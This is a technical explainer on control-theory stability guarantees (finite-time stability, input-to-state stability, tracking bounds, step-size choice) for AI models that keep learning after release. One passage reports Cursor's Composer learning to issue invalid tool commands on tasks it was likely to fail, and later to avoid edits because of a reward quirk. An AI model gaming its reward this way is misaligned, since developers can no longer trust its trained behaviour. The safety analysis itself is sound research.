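# Bounded-horizon stability guarantees for AI systems that keep learning after deployment

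## Models that keep learning, seen as systems with inputs

A bounded-horizon stability guarantee is a mathematical statement that a changing quantity will stay within a stated limit for a stated number of steps, provided that disturbances to it stay within their own limit. Such guarantees come from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics concerned with keeping changing systems close to an intended course. The quantity can be the altitude of an aircraft or the parameters of a machine-learning model, the numbers that determine its output for each input.

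Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release. Some systems keep updating theirs during use, so a safety test may describe a version that is replaced within hours. A stability guarantee could keep the test results relevant for longer by limiting how far the parameters can have moved since the test. How strong the guarantee can be depends on the update rule and on what can disturb the parameters.

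### Systems that update after release

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or advertisements a person sees, are the most established case. The system displays items, waits a set period for clicks or purchases, and trains on the resulting logs as they arrive. *CS3* (2026) describes this practice, called online learning, as widely adopted in industry. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, whose advertising system serves over 400 million users. One component ranks advertisements for each request and logs the responses. Another estimates the commercial value of further candidates. A third trains on both streams in small batches and sends the new parameters to the serving machines in real time.

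Language models have begun to work this way too. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. They noted that most other providers released a new model every few months.

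Cursor then extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could ship an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into scores, and uses the scores to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the result and releases it if the tests show no significant regression. In a live comparison between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

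Adaptive controllers, another family, control a physical process and revise their own settings as they learn how it responds. The iLet, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, starts from the user's body weight alone, according to the FDA, the US medical regulator. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* (2025) says the pump then uses "autonomous lifelong learning" to adapt its doses to the user's changing needs. The pump sets doses every five minutes.

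*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (Altawaitan and Atanasov, 2026) takes a similar approach with a four-rotor drone. A small onboard neural network predicts how the drone will move, and a controller plans from those predictions. When the drone carries a payload equal to 35% of its weight, the software retunes one small matrix in each layer of the network and leaves the other weights frozen.

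### Loss, gradient, policy and distribution shift

Training needs a measure of failure. The loss, f(θ), is a number that grows as a model with parameters θ performs worse on some body of data. The gradient, ∇f(θ), gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Gradient descent, the basic training method, takes a small step the opposite way:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η∇f(θ(k))

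Here k counts the updates and η is the step size, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The optimum, θ*, is the set of parameters with the lowest loss.

Tab and Composer learn from rewards instead of correct answers, which is called reinforcement learning (the "RL" in both titles). The model is a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of Tab's reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the best policy shows a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. Training makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely by following an estimated gradient of the average reward. That estimate is reliable only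 when the data come from the policy being trained. After an update, the existing data come from the previous policy, which is why Cursor releases new versions so quickly.

Distribution shift is a change in the statistics of the data that a model meets. Live-stream advertising is an extreme case, because the scene and the products on sale can each change within minutes (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *TAGR*). Performance can fall quickly once data depart from the training conditions, and Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) stress in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that even minor changes can matter. The shift causes only this loss of performance in a model with frozen parameters, but in one that keeps learning it also moves θ*, the point towards which the updates head.

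### The update rule as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a rule that gives the next state of something from its present state. Gradient descent is a dynamical system with θ as the state. Lessard (2022) develops this parallel in detail in *The Analysis of Optimization Algorithms*. Proving that a training algorithm converges on every loss in some class is much the same task as proving that a controller keeps every machine in some class stable.

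A deployed learner also receives influences from outside, so its rule needs a second argument:

θ(k+1) = F(θ(k), w(k))

The function F is the update rule, and w(k) is the disturbance, or input, at update k. For gradient descent with imperfect data, the rule becomes

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η(∇f<sub>k</sub>(θ(k)) + e(k))

where f<sub>k</sub> is the loss on the data of the moment and e(k) is the error in the estimated gradient. Distribution shift enters through the change from one f<sub>k</sub> to the next. Noise and bad feedback enter through e(k).

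Eising and Dörfler (2024), in *On analysis of open optimization algorithms*, call an algorithm with such outside inputs "open". They warn that its behaviour without noise guarantees nothing about its behaviour with noise, and that the fastest-converging algorithm can be a poor choice for a noisy setting. Training data can also count as an input. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, treats replacing one training example with another as an outside disturbance. The resulting bound depends on both how strongly a single example affects the update and how much the algorithm's dynamics amplify that effect.

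The difference between noise and bad feedback matters for safety because more data of the same kind reduces only the noise. Noise comes from training on a finite sample, and Jackson and colleagues found that Composer needs large batches to reduce it. Bad feedback repeatedly pushes the model in one direction. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, a quirk in the reward made asking clarifying questions safer than making risky edits, and the rate of editing began to drop steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. The iLet insulin pump can also receive bad feedback. Beta Bionics warns people who take hydroxyurea not to use the pump, because the drug can make glucose readings falsely high and the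 pump may then deliver too much insulin.

For an adaptive controller, the state must include the physical process along with the learned parameters, because two parts that are each stable alone can be unstable together. Eising and Dörfler show this with a machine described by one number, ξ, which follows ξ(k+1) = −ξ(k) + ν(k), where ν is the control signal. If the controller always applies its ideal signal, ν = Kξ, the machine settles for any K between 0 and 2. If the controller instead moves towards that ideal one gradient step at a time, the steps converge for any step size between 0 and 2, provided ξ is held still. When the machine and this controller are connected, the system is unstable for every such K and step size. A similar loop arises when a model's outputs alter the data it later learns from.

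### Equilibrium, Lyapunov function and contraction in one dimension

A model with a single parameter shows the main ideas of stability. Let the loss be f(θ) = (μ/2)(θ − θ*)², a bowl whose lowest point is θ*. The number μ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the sides rise. The gradient is μ(θ − θ*), so each update of gradient descent gives

θ(k+1) − θ* = (1 − ημ)(θ(k) − θ*)

With μ = 2 and η = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.8. A parameter that starts 10 units from the optimum is 8 units away after one update, 6.4 after two, and about 1.1 after ten.

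The point θ* is an equilibrium because the gradient there is zero, so a model that starts at θ* stays there. The equilibrium is stable in this example only because the step size is small enough. At η = 1.1 the multiplier becomes −1.2, so each update moves the model past the optimum and leaves it further away than before.

A Lyapunov function can prove that a system is stable without tracing every possible path. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in 1892. The function is a non-negative measure of distance from the target that shrinks at every step, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. In the example, V(θ) = (θ − θ*)² works. Each update multiplies V by 0.8², or 0.64, from any starting point, which proves stability for all paths at once.

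An update is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor below 1. For example, if the factor is 0.8 and two copies of the model start at θ = 3 and θ = 8 and receive the same data, the gap between them shrinks from 5 to at most 4, then to at most 3.2. Davydov and Bullo (2024) explain in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* that a contracting update rule with a constant input has exactly one equilibrium, and that every path approaches it at a geometric rate. A proof of contraction does not require knowing θ*, which is useful when the optimum is unknown and moving. *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (2024) shows that contraction is enough to bound how far an algorithm lags behind a solution that changes over time.

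Disturbances are easy to add to the example. Suppose the gradient error e is always 1, as a consistent flaw in the feedback might make it. The parameter no longer settles at θ* but half a unit below it, at a distance of e/μ, and further training leaves it there. If the error instead alternates between +1 and −1, the parameter ends up within about 0.06 of θ*. A sudden shift in the data that moves the optimum by 3 units leaves a settled model 3 units off, and sixteen updates bring the gap below 0.1. For any sequence of gradient errors around a fixed optimum, the distance after T updates is at most

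0.8<sup>T</sup> × (starting distance) + 0.5 × (largest error)

The first term fades and the second does not. Control theorists call a bound of this shape input-to-state stability.

The bound limits the distance to θ*, but θ* is only as good as the loss that defines it. If the developers treat a flawed reward as the true objective, e can be zero while the model converges on the wrong behaviour. Composer's broken tool calls count as a disturbance only relative to what Cursor actually wanted. The bound also may not hold for large networks, because their losses rarely form a single bowl and their updates need not contract.

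### Why the horizon is finite

Classical stability theory often concerns what happens as time goes to infinity, but deployed models seldom run indefinitely under one set of rules. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a production recommender that undergoes full training once a day. Between those sessions, smaller updates change the table entries for particular features while the dense weights of one module stay frozen. A guarantee for the smaller updates therefore has to hold for one day. Developers also release new versions of their models. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports, followed it with Composer 2.5.

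These schedules set the horizon, T, which is the number of updates a guarantee must cover. At Tab's pace of 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle, a day holds 12 to 16 updates. At Composer's fastest pace, a safety review every four weeks would leave about 134 updates between reviews. Each review or retraining begins a new window, and someone must then check again that the model starts within the limit the guarantee assumes.

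The assumptions also hold only for a limited time. Bounds on gradient error or the speed of distribution shift come from past data, so confidence in them weakens the further ahead they are applied. Developers also change the system. When Cursor corrected Composer's reward, it changed the function F, so any proof about the old update rule would no longer have applied.

A guarantee can hold over a short window even when none exists for unlimited time. Suppose the loss curves slightly downward in some direction, so that each update multiplies a deviation by 1.01. Over an infinite run, the deviation grows without limit. It grows by only 17% over 16 updates, which may be harmless, but nearly quadruples over 134. Conversely, a proof of eventual convergence can allow the deviation to grow large first. Lessard gives the usual statement of geometric convergence, that the distance after k steps is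 at most Kρ<sup>k</sup> times the starting distance, with ρ below 1. K can become very large as ρ approaches its smallest possible value. For a model in service for only a few dozen updates, K may matter more than ρ.

Catastrophic forgetting and regret are related to stability but measure different things. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when training on new data overwrites them, and it can happen while the parameters stay within their bound. Regret is the total extra loss a learner incurs over a whole run compared with a reference choice of parameters, so it can be low even if the run includes a brief but dangerous excursion.

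## Choosing what the guarantee promises, and for how long

Control theory has two main stability guarantees for a system under disturbance. Finite-time stability means the state stays within a stated limit for a stated number of updates. With input-to-state stability (ISS), the limit depends on the size of the disturbance and holds for as long as the system runs. A system can have either property without the other, so developers have to choose based on how long the model runs between resets and what they know about the disturbances.

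### A limit that holds for a window

Let r be the largest distance from the target at which the state x may start, and let R be a larger distance that it must not reach. A system is finite-time stable for r, R and the horizon T if

‖x(0)‖ ≤ r implies ‖x(k)‖ < R for every k from 1 to T

where ‖x‖ is the size of x in some chosen measure. The definition does not require the state to converge. The state may even head steadily outwards, provided it has not reached R when the window closes.

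*On the Use of Backstepping to Achieve Finite Time Stability* (Galeani, Onori and colleagues, 2005) traces finite-time stability to a 1953 paper by G. Kamenkov. Peter Dorato studied it in 1961 for linear systems that vary with time, calling it "short-time stability". *On the stability of systems defined over a finite time interval* (Infante and Weiss, 1965) developed a theory for nonlinear systems. *Finite time stability under perturbing forces and on product spaces* (Weiss and Infante, 1967) cites the need for a more practical concept than classical stability as one motive. The abstract of *Practical Stability and Lyapunov Functions* gives LaSalle and Lefschetz's example of an aircraft that may oscillate around a mathematically unstable path and still fly acceptably. It adds the case of a space vehicle travelling between two points, where only the journey matters.

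For a linear system, x(k+1) = Ax(k), there is an exact test. The matrix A turns each state into the next, so the state after k steps is A<sup>k</sup>x(0). Amato, Carbone and colleagues, in *Finite-Time Stability of Discrete-Time Systems*, prove that the system is finite-time stable exactly when

(A<sup>T</sup>)<sup>k</sup>MA<sup>k</sup> < (R/r)²M for every k from 1 to the horizon

Here A<sup>T</sup> is the transpose of A, and M is a positive definite matrix that sets how much each component of the state counts towards its size. If all components count equally, the test requires that no power of A up to the horizon stretches any vector by a factor of R/r or more. The test is exact because, if some power did, a state that started at distance r in the stretched direction would reach R.

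Amato and colleagues use two three-dimensional systems to show that this property is independent of classical stability. The first system always returns to zero eventually, but a state that starts at size 1 can first grow past 1.78, and the test fails at the third step. The second system is unstable, with one direction that grows by about 10.5% per step, yet no state that starts within size 1 reaches 2.13 in five steps.

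A developer rarely knows A exactly, because it depends on the curvature of the loss. Amato and colleagues therefore give an equivalent test based on Lyapunov functions. If A depends linearly on q uncertain numbers, each within a known range, the developer only has to check the combinations of their extreme values. There are 2<sup>q</sup> combinations, about a million for 20 uncertain numbers, so the method suits a small adaptive component better than a whole network.

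For nonlinear systems in continuous time, Galeani and colleagues use a test that W. Garrard published in 1972. The system passes if, everywhere between r and R, the distance from the target grows at a relative rate of at most

(1/T) ln(R/r)

For example, a state that may at most double in 30 units of time can grow by up to 2.3% per unit. The test places no condition on states closer to the target than r, because they are within the limit. A classical Lyapunov proof instead requires the distance measure to shrink everywhere except at the target.

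### Other meanings of "finite-time"

Much of the control literature uses "finite-time stability" to mean that the state reaches its target exactly, after a finite time, and stays there. Sanjay Bhat and Dennis Bernstein formalised this property in 2000. Bingöl (2026), in *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control*, warns that it shares little with the window property beyond the name. Exact convergence is stronger than classical stability, whereas the window property neither implies classical stability nor follows from it. Terms such as "fixed-time" and "predefined-time" stability belong to the Bhat-Bernstein family and concern a deadline for reaching the target.

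A proof of the window property can let a Lyapunov function V grow, as long as its growth rate is at most proportional to V. A proof of exact convergence requires V to shrink at a rate of at least cV<sup>α</sup>, with c positive and α between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, this minimum rate becomes larger relative to V as V gets smaller, so V reaches zero in finite time. With c = 1 and α = ½, a system that starts at V = 4 reaches the target within 4 units of time.

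Ordinary gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss lacks this property, because each update removes only a fraction of the remaining distance. Even in systems that would otherwise have it, persistent disturbances usually destroy it. In an example from Bingöl, V changes at the rate −√V + 1, where the 1 represents a disturbance. If V starts above 1, it approaches 1 but never reaches it, so it never reaches zero either. Bingöl also reviewed published controllers and found that errors in estimation and approximation often weaken a claim of exact convergence to a claim of getting near the target. Exact convergence is therefore seldom a realistic promise for a model that learns from noisy data.

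Machine-learning theorists use "finite-time" in a third sense, for results that typically bound a learner's average error after k updates, for instance by a quantity that shrinks like 1/√k. Such a result measures how fast the system learns, but the average can be low even when some runs are dangerous. If one run in a hundred ends with an error of 10 and the others end with zero, the average error is only 0.1. A bound on the final error also doesn't limit how far the model strays before then.

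### A limit that depends on the disturbance

The control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced ISS in 1989. In discrete time, a system is ISS if every run satisfies

‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The function β accounts for the starting point. It grows with the initial distance and fades to zero as k increases. The function γ, called the gain, converts the size of the disturbance into the size of the lasting deviation. It is zero without a disturbance and grows with the disturbance. In the previous section's one-parameter example, β was 0.8<sup>k</sup> times the starting distance and γ was half the largest gradient error.

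The same two functions must work for every starting point and every bounded disturbance. An ISS system therefore returns to its target once disturbances cease. If they continue, the system ends up within a distance of the target that depends only on their size. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* also gives an equivalent test. A system is ISS if and only if it has a Lyapunov function whose rate of change is at most the sum of a negative term, whose magnitude grows without limit as the state moves away from the target, and a positive term that grows with the disturbance. Far from the target, the negative term is larger in magnitude, so the state moves back toward the target.

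A chain of ISS systems is itself ISS if each system feeds only the next and nothing flows back. This is useful for a recommender in which one learning component supplies data to the next, but the result no longer applies directly once users' responses create a feedback loop.

Researchers who study input-to-state stability (ISS) usually ask whether a gain exists, which Sontag describes as a deliberate choice, but a developer also needs to know how large the gain is. A proof that a model is ISS could be correct with a gain of 2 or 2 million, and the guarantee may be useful only with the smaller one.

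Full ISS is often too strong a requirement, because the pull back towards the target can level off. In Sontag's example, the state changes at the rate −arctan(x) + u, where u is the disturbance. The pull can never exceed π/2, or about 1.57. Under a constant disturbance of 1, the state settles at about 1.6, and under one of 1.5, it settles at about 14. A constant disturbance of 1.6 exceeds the greatest possible pull, so the state grows forever. Three weaker properties deal with cases like this.

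*Small-disturbance ISS* requires the ISS bound only while the disturbance stays below a fixed threshold, which is π/2 in Sontag's example. The system may still start in any state its definition allows. *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2023) places the property between ISS and the weaker integral version. The property suits learning from estimated gradients, and *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves it for gradient descent on a class of losses that need not be convex. The threshold alone is not enough for a useful guarantee, because the deviation can become enormous when the disturbance is just below it, as in Sontag's example.

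*Local ISS* applies only when both the starting point and the disturbance are within set limits. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)²/4 has two valleys, at θ = −1 and θ = 1, with a ridge between them. Between the ridge and either valley, the gradient's magnitude peaks at about 0.385. With very small steps, a model that starts in the valley at 1 stays on its side of the ridge if every gradient error is below that figure. A larger persistent error can carry it into the other valley, where it will remain after the error stops. Since the losses of neural networks have many valleys, a local claim is often the most a developer can hope to prove.

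*Integral ISS* bounds the state by the accumulated disturbance instead of its peak. It suits disturbances that come in bursts, such as a few hours of corrupted logs, because the bound depends on how long a burst lasts as well as how high it peaks. Sontag's example is integral ISS. A modest disturbance that never stops can accumulate without limit, so integral ISS does not ensure that bounded disturbances produce bounded states. Over a fixed window, however, a bounded disturbance has a finite total, so the bound is also finite.

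### Comparing the two in one dimension

The simplest system with a disturbance shows why neither main property implies the other:

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k)

For a model with one parameter, x is the distance θ − θ*, a is 1 − ημ, and w is −η times the gradient error. If a is positive and |w| never exceeds W, repeated substitution gives

|x(k)| ≤ a<sup>k</sup>|x(0)| + W(1 + a + a² + … + a<sup>k−1</sup>)

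Suppose a = 1.02, x(0) = 1 and W = 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, these values describe a direction in which the loss curves slightly downwards (μ = −0.2) and the gradient error is at most 0.1. Here θ* is the top of a ridge, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its lowest. After 30 updates, the starting distance contributes at most 1.81 and the disturbances at most 0.41, so the state stays below about 2.22. The system is therefore finite-time stable for that limit over those 30 updates.

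The guarantee falls short of input-to-state stability (ISS) because no bound holds for all time. The worst-case deviation is about 10 after 100 updates and about 21 after 134, the number Composer could undergo between reviews held every four weeks. Because the deviation grows exponentially, relaxing the limit adds little time. Doubling the limit from 3 to 6 extends the guarantee only from 42 updates to 74.

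Now let a = 0.98, with the same W. The effect of the starting point fades, and the combined effect of the disturbances can never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.5. The system is ISS, with a lasting bound of 0.5. But suppose the model must start within 0.1 and stay below 0.2 for 30 updates. If every disturbance is +0.01, the state can pass 0.2 at the fifteenth update, so this ISS system is not finite-time stable for those limits. An ISS bound guarantees some limit over every window, but that limit may be looser than the application can tolerate.

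Finite-time stability therefore suits a system that is reliably reset, such as a recommender that is fully retrained every night, and that must stay within a known limit between resets. It can also cover a mildly unstable update rule, for which no permanent guarantee exists. ISS suits a system that runs without resets. It is also more informative when the size of future disturbances is uncertain, because the gain shows how the guarantee weakens as disturbances grow.

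### "AI dynamics stability"

Ullrich and colleagues proposed a notion of stability specifically for AI systems in 2025. It concerns a system's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs for each input. Let D(t) be the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the behaviour at time t and the behaviour one step earlier. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero if they are identical. A system has "AI dynamics stability" if

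D(t+1) − D(t) ≤ 0

at all times except the moments when outside circumstances change. In other words, after each change in circumstances, the steps in behaviour must not get larger. Ullrich and colleagues draw their conclusion about stability for the limit as time goes to infinity.

The definition applies only to systems with an internal memory that persists between uses. Ullrich and colleagues exclude ordinary transformers, the networks behind most language models, because a transformer's behaviour depends only on the current input. A transformer that keeps updating its weights would arguably qualify, because the weights would then record its history.

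Measuring behaviour instead of parameters is an advantage, since behaviour is what can cause harm. But the condition does not limit how far behaviour can move in total. Suppose a model's output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each update raises the average by 0.1. D is then 0.005 at every step, so it never increases and the model meets the condition, but after 100 updates the average has moved by 10 standard deviations. Even if the shifts shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so that D falls towards zero, their total has no limit.

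Ullrich and colleagues treat the KL divergence as a Lyapunov function, but D measures distance from where the system was a moment ago, not from a fixed target as a Lyapunov function does. The exception for changing circumstances could also excuse nearly every step in live-stream advertising, where circumstances can change between almost any two updates.

A finite-time version would avoid these problems. It would require each updated model's divergence from the version that passed the safety tests to stay below a stated limit for T updates. That would need an estimate of how much each update can change the outputs across all relevant inputs, which is hard to obtain for a large model.

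### When a stable system is also safe

Ullrich and colleagues define AI safety as ensuring that a system functions as intended throughout its lifecycle while preventing harm. Stability is not always necessary for this, and it is not sufficient, because a model that gives dangerous advice and never changes is stable. Limiting how far parameters move can help preserve existing good behaviour, but only if someone has shown how parameters relate to behaviour.

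A network's parameters can move a long way without changing its outputs. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, doubling all the weights and biases that feed a layer and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged. A tiny movement of the parameters can also reverse a decision that lies near a threshold. For example, Tab's ideal policy in the simplified reward example hides a suggestion with a 24.9% chance of acceptance and shows one with a 25.1% chance.

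A specification states the precise behaviour that the guarantee must preserve, and so determines which parameters are acceptable. Suppose tests show that a controller's largest possible dose is 2 units below the specified maximum, and that moving the parameters by a distance of 1 changes any dose by at most 0.5 units. All parameters within a distance of 4 from the tested ones then respect the maximum. A stability proof showing that the parameters stay within that distance is therefore a safety guarantee for this requirement, but not for others, such as a minimum dose.

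Some specifications require the system to change. Ullrich and colleagues define a companion property, "circumstance sensitivity", which requires behaviour to respond by a specified amount when certain conditions change. They suggest checking whether a self-driving car's decision responds when a child on the pavement behaves slightly differently. A frozen model satisfies every limit on parameter movement, but it may fail such a requirement once its surroundings differ from its training data. Limiting learning too tightly could then make the system less safe.

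A complete claim must therefore state six things. The table shows them for the example with a = 1.02.

| What to state | In the example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| State | x, the distance from θ* | A bound on parameters may leave outputs, or a machine under the model's control, free to move |
| Norm (the measure of size) | Absolute value | The same movement can be small in one measure and large in another |
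| Starting set | \|x(0)\| ≤ 1 | The proof covers no run that begins outside it |
| Disturbance limit | \|w\| ≤ 0.01 | Doubling it raises the 30-update bound from 2.22 to 2.62 |
| Horizon | T = 30 | At 134 updates the bound is about 21 |
| Permitted set | \|x\| < 2.22 | Every state in it must meet the specification |

Published claims can be hard to compare because they leave some of this unclear. Bingöl had to record, study by study, which variable each proof covered. The choice of norm can also change a result considerably. In an example from Galeani and colleagues, a controller keeps every state that starts within a distance of 9 inside that distance forever, when distance is measured in transformed coordinates. In the original coordinates, the same controller guarantees that a state starting within a distance of 1 will stay within 5.

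The starting set matters most when one window follows another. With a = 1.02, a run that begins at 1 can end at 2.22, outside the starting set, so the developer must reset the model or prove a new, looser bound. Without a reset, the worst case after three windows is about 8.4. With a = 0.98 and the same disturbances, a run that begins at 1 ends no higher than 0.77, inside the starting set, so the same guarantee applies to each new window as long as the disturbance limit holds.

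## Bounding gradient updates that follow a moving optimum

When a model learns by gradient descent, the natural state to bound is its distance from the current optimum, D(k) = ‖θ(k) − θ*(k)‖. If the loss is bowl-shaped, a short derivation gives a bound on D(k) after any number of updates, even when the gradients have errors and the optimum moves.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation assumes that every loss f<sub>k</sub> is strongly convex, with curvature of at least μ in every direction, and smooth, with curvature of at most L. The gradient error e(k) has length at most e, and the optimum moves by at most d between consecutive updates.

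Suppose first that the gradient is exact and the optimum stays still. The gradient is zero at θ*(k), so at θ(k) it equals the gap between the two points multiplied by the average curvature between them. In a direction with curvature h, the update therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. Since h lies between μ and L, this multiplier lies between 1 − ηL and 1 − ημ. If η is at most 2/(μ + L), its magnitude never exceeds 1 − ημ, so

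‖θ(k) − η∇f<sub>k</sub>(θ(k)) − θ*(k)‖ ≤ (1 − ημ)D(k)

The gradient error shifts the new parameters by at most ηe:

‖θ(k+1) − θ*(k)‖ ≤ (1 − ημ)D(k) + ηe

The optimum then moves by up to d, in the worst case directly away from the model:

D(k+1) ≤ (1 − ημ)D(k) + ηe + d

Applying this inequality T times gives

D(T) ≤ (1 − ημ)<sup>T</sup>D(0) + [1 − (1 − ημ)<sup>T</sup>] × (ηe + d)/(ημ)

As T grows, the bound approaches a lasting value of (ηe + d)/(ημ), which is the same as e/μ + d/(ημ).

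Take η = 0.1, μ = 1, e = 0.05, d = 0.01 and D(0) = 1. Each update multiplies the old distance by at most 0.9 and adds at most 0.015. The bound is 0.915 after one update, about 0.446 after ten and about 0.253 after 20. Its limit is 0.15, with 0.05 from gradient error and 0.1 from drift. The step size is valid if L is at most 19.

This result is an input-to-state stability bound, with a gain of 1 for gradient error and 10 for drift. It also gives any model that starts within 0.15 of the optimum a finite-time guarantee that applies again at the end of each period. Developers can compare the predicted curve with measurements during operation.

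The tracking bound holds for any number of updates, but it does not limit how far the model moves from the version that passed its safety tests, because the optimum can keep moving. A model that was within 0.15 of the optimum when tested can be as far as 0.3 + 0.01T from the tested parameters after T updates. That is 0.5 after 20 updates and 1.64 after 134. The safety guarantee therefore still has a finite horizon, which would be 370 updates with the limit of 4 from the earlier dosing example.

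The drift term cannot be improved without further assumptions. Madden, Becker and Dall'Anese (2020) prove in *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods* that for every permitted step size, some sequence of losses makes the model trail the optimum by exactly d/(ημ). In their construction, the optimum moves at constant speed in a straight line along the direction in which the loss curves least.

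Errors proportional to the gradient change the contraction factor instead of adding a constant. *Bounds for the Tracking Error and Dynamic Regret of Inexact Online Optimization* (2023) finds that such errors slow convergence and increase the lasting distance from the optimum. A crude version of this result follows from the derivation above. If the error is at most 2% of the gradient and L is 19, the factor rises from 0.9 to 0.938. With drift of 0.01, the bound on the lasting distance then rises from 0.1 to 0.16.

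The bound also depends heavily on μ. If the data never vary in some direction, the loss can be flat in that direction, which makes μ zero. Updates with a step size of at most 2/L still do not increase the distance by themselves, but they no longer correct past errors. The bound becomes D(0) + T(ηe + d), which is 1.3 after 20 updates in the example and about 3 after 134. This may be enough for a short window, but the bound grows without limit as T increases. Non-convex losses need other conditions.

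### Choosing a step size when the data drift

The lasting bound e/μ + d/(ημ) falls as the step size grows, so it is smallest at the largest step the curvature allows. This is because the bound treats gradient error as a constant push in the worst direction, which smaller steps do not reduce. Smaller steps do reduce the effect of random noise, because they average over many examples.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the average squared distance, up to a constant factor, by

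(1 − ημ)<sup>T</sup>D(0)² + ησ²/μ + (d/(ημ))²

Here σ² is the largest variance of the gradient estimate, and d bounds the root-mean-square drift. The noise term grows with the step size η, while the drift term shrinks. Their sum is smallest at η = (2d²/(μσ²))<sup>1/3</sup>, unless this exceeds 1/(2L), the largest step the analysis permits. Below that limit, multiplying d by eight makes the best step size four times as large, and multiplying σ² by eight halves it.

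The table shows the trade-off for a one-parameter model with μ = 1, steady drift of 0.01 per update, and random gradient noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column replaces that noise with an error of at most 0.05 in the worst direction.

| Step size | Lag from drift | Spread from noise | Typical distance (root mean square) | Worst-case bound, e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
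| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

For these values, the formula from Cutler and colleagues gives a recommended step size of about 0.093. They also show that if drift is small relative to noise, the model can reach its lasting error sooner by starting with a large step and moving it halfway towards the recommended value at each stage. This helps most when the window is short and the model starts far from the optimum.

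An adaptive schedule can respond to drift as it happens. For linear regression, Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, keep a running estimate, v, of the squared distance to the optimum. With n parameters and B examples per update, their step size is

vB / ((n + 1)v + σ²n)

up to a fixed maximum. When v is large, noise matters less and the schedule takes large steps. As v shrinks, so do the steps. In a simulation where the optimum jumped every 40 updates, the step size rose at each jump and then declined. The schedule needs to know the size of the drift. If it is unknown, Fahrbach and colleagues estimate it from the model's own recent movement, though after a sudden shift the model covers only part of the gap at each update, so the estimate may start too low.

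They also tested a small neural network that classified pancreatic cells while the mix of cell types changed three times over 600 updates. They trained it with Adam, which scales the step separately for each parameter. An initial step size of 0.01 gave the lowest total extra loss, while 0.1 made training diverge. Resetting Adam at each shift reduced the extra loss further.

Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*, prove that to balance drift against noise over a window of T updates, the step size η should be constant within the window but smaller for longer windows, for example proportional to 1/√T. The usual schedule for stationary data, which shrinks as 1/k at update k, adapts too slowly to late shifts. Their method also clips each gradient to a maximum length λ, so a single corrupted example can move the parameters by at most ηλ.

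### Momentum and steady drift

Many training methods add momentum, which carries part of each movement into the next. In the "heavy-ball" version, the model has a velocity v(k) as well as parameters:

v(k+1) = βv(k) − η∇f<sub>k</sub>(θ(k))

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + v(k+1)

The momentum coefficient β lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a common choice. With momentum, a stability proof has to cover the velocity as well as the parameters, because a model at the optimum will leave it if its velocity is high.

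Momentum can reduce the lag when the optimum moves steadily. In the straight-line example from Madden and colleagues, the heavy-ball method lags by (1 − β)d/(ημ). With β = 0.9, this is a tenth of the lag of plain gradient descent at the same step size. If each method instead uses its own standard settings, which depend on the condition number κ = L/μ, the lag is (κ + 1)d/2 for gradient descent and √κ × d for heavy-ball. For κ = 19 and d = 0.01, these lags are 0.1 and about 0.044.

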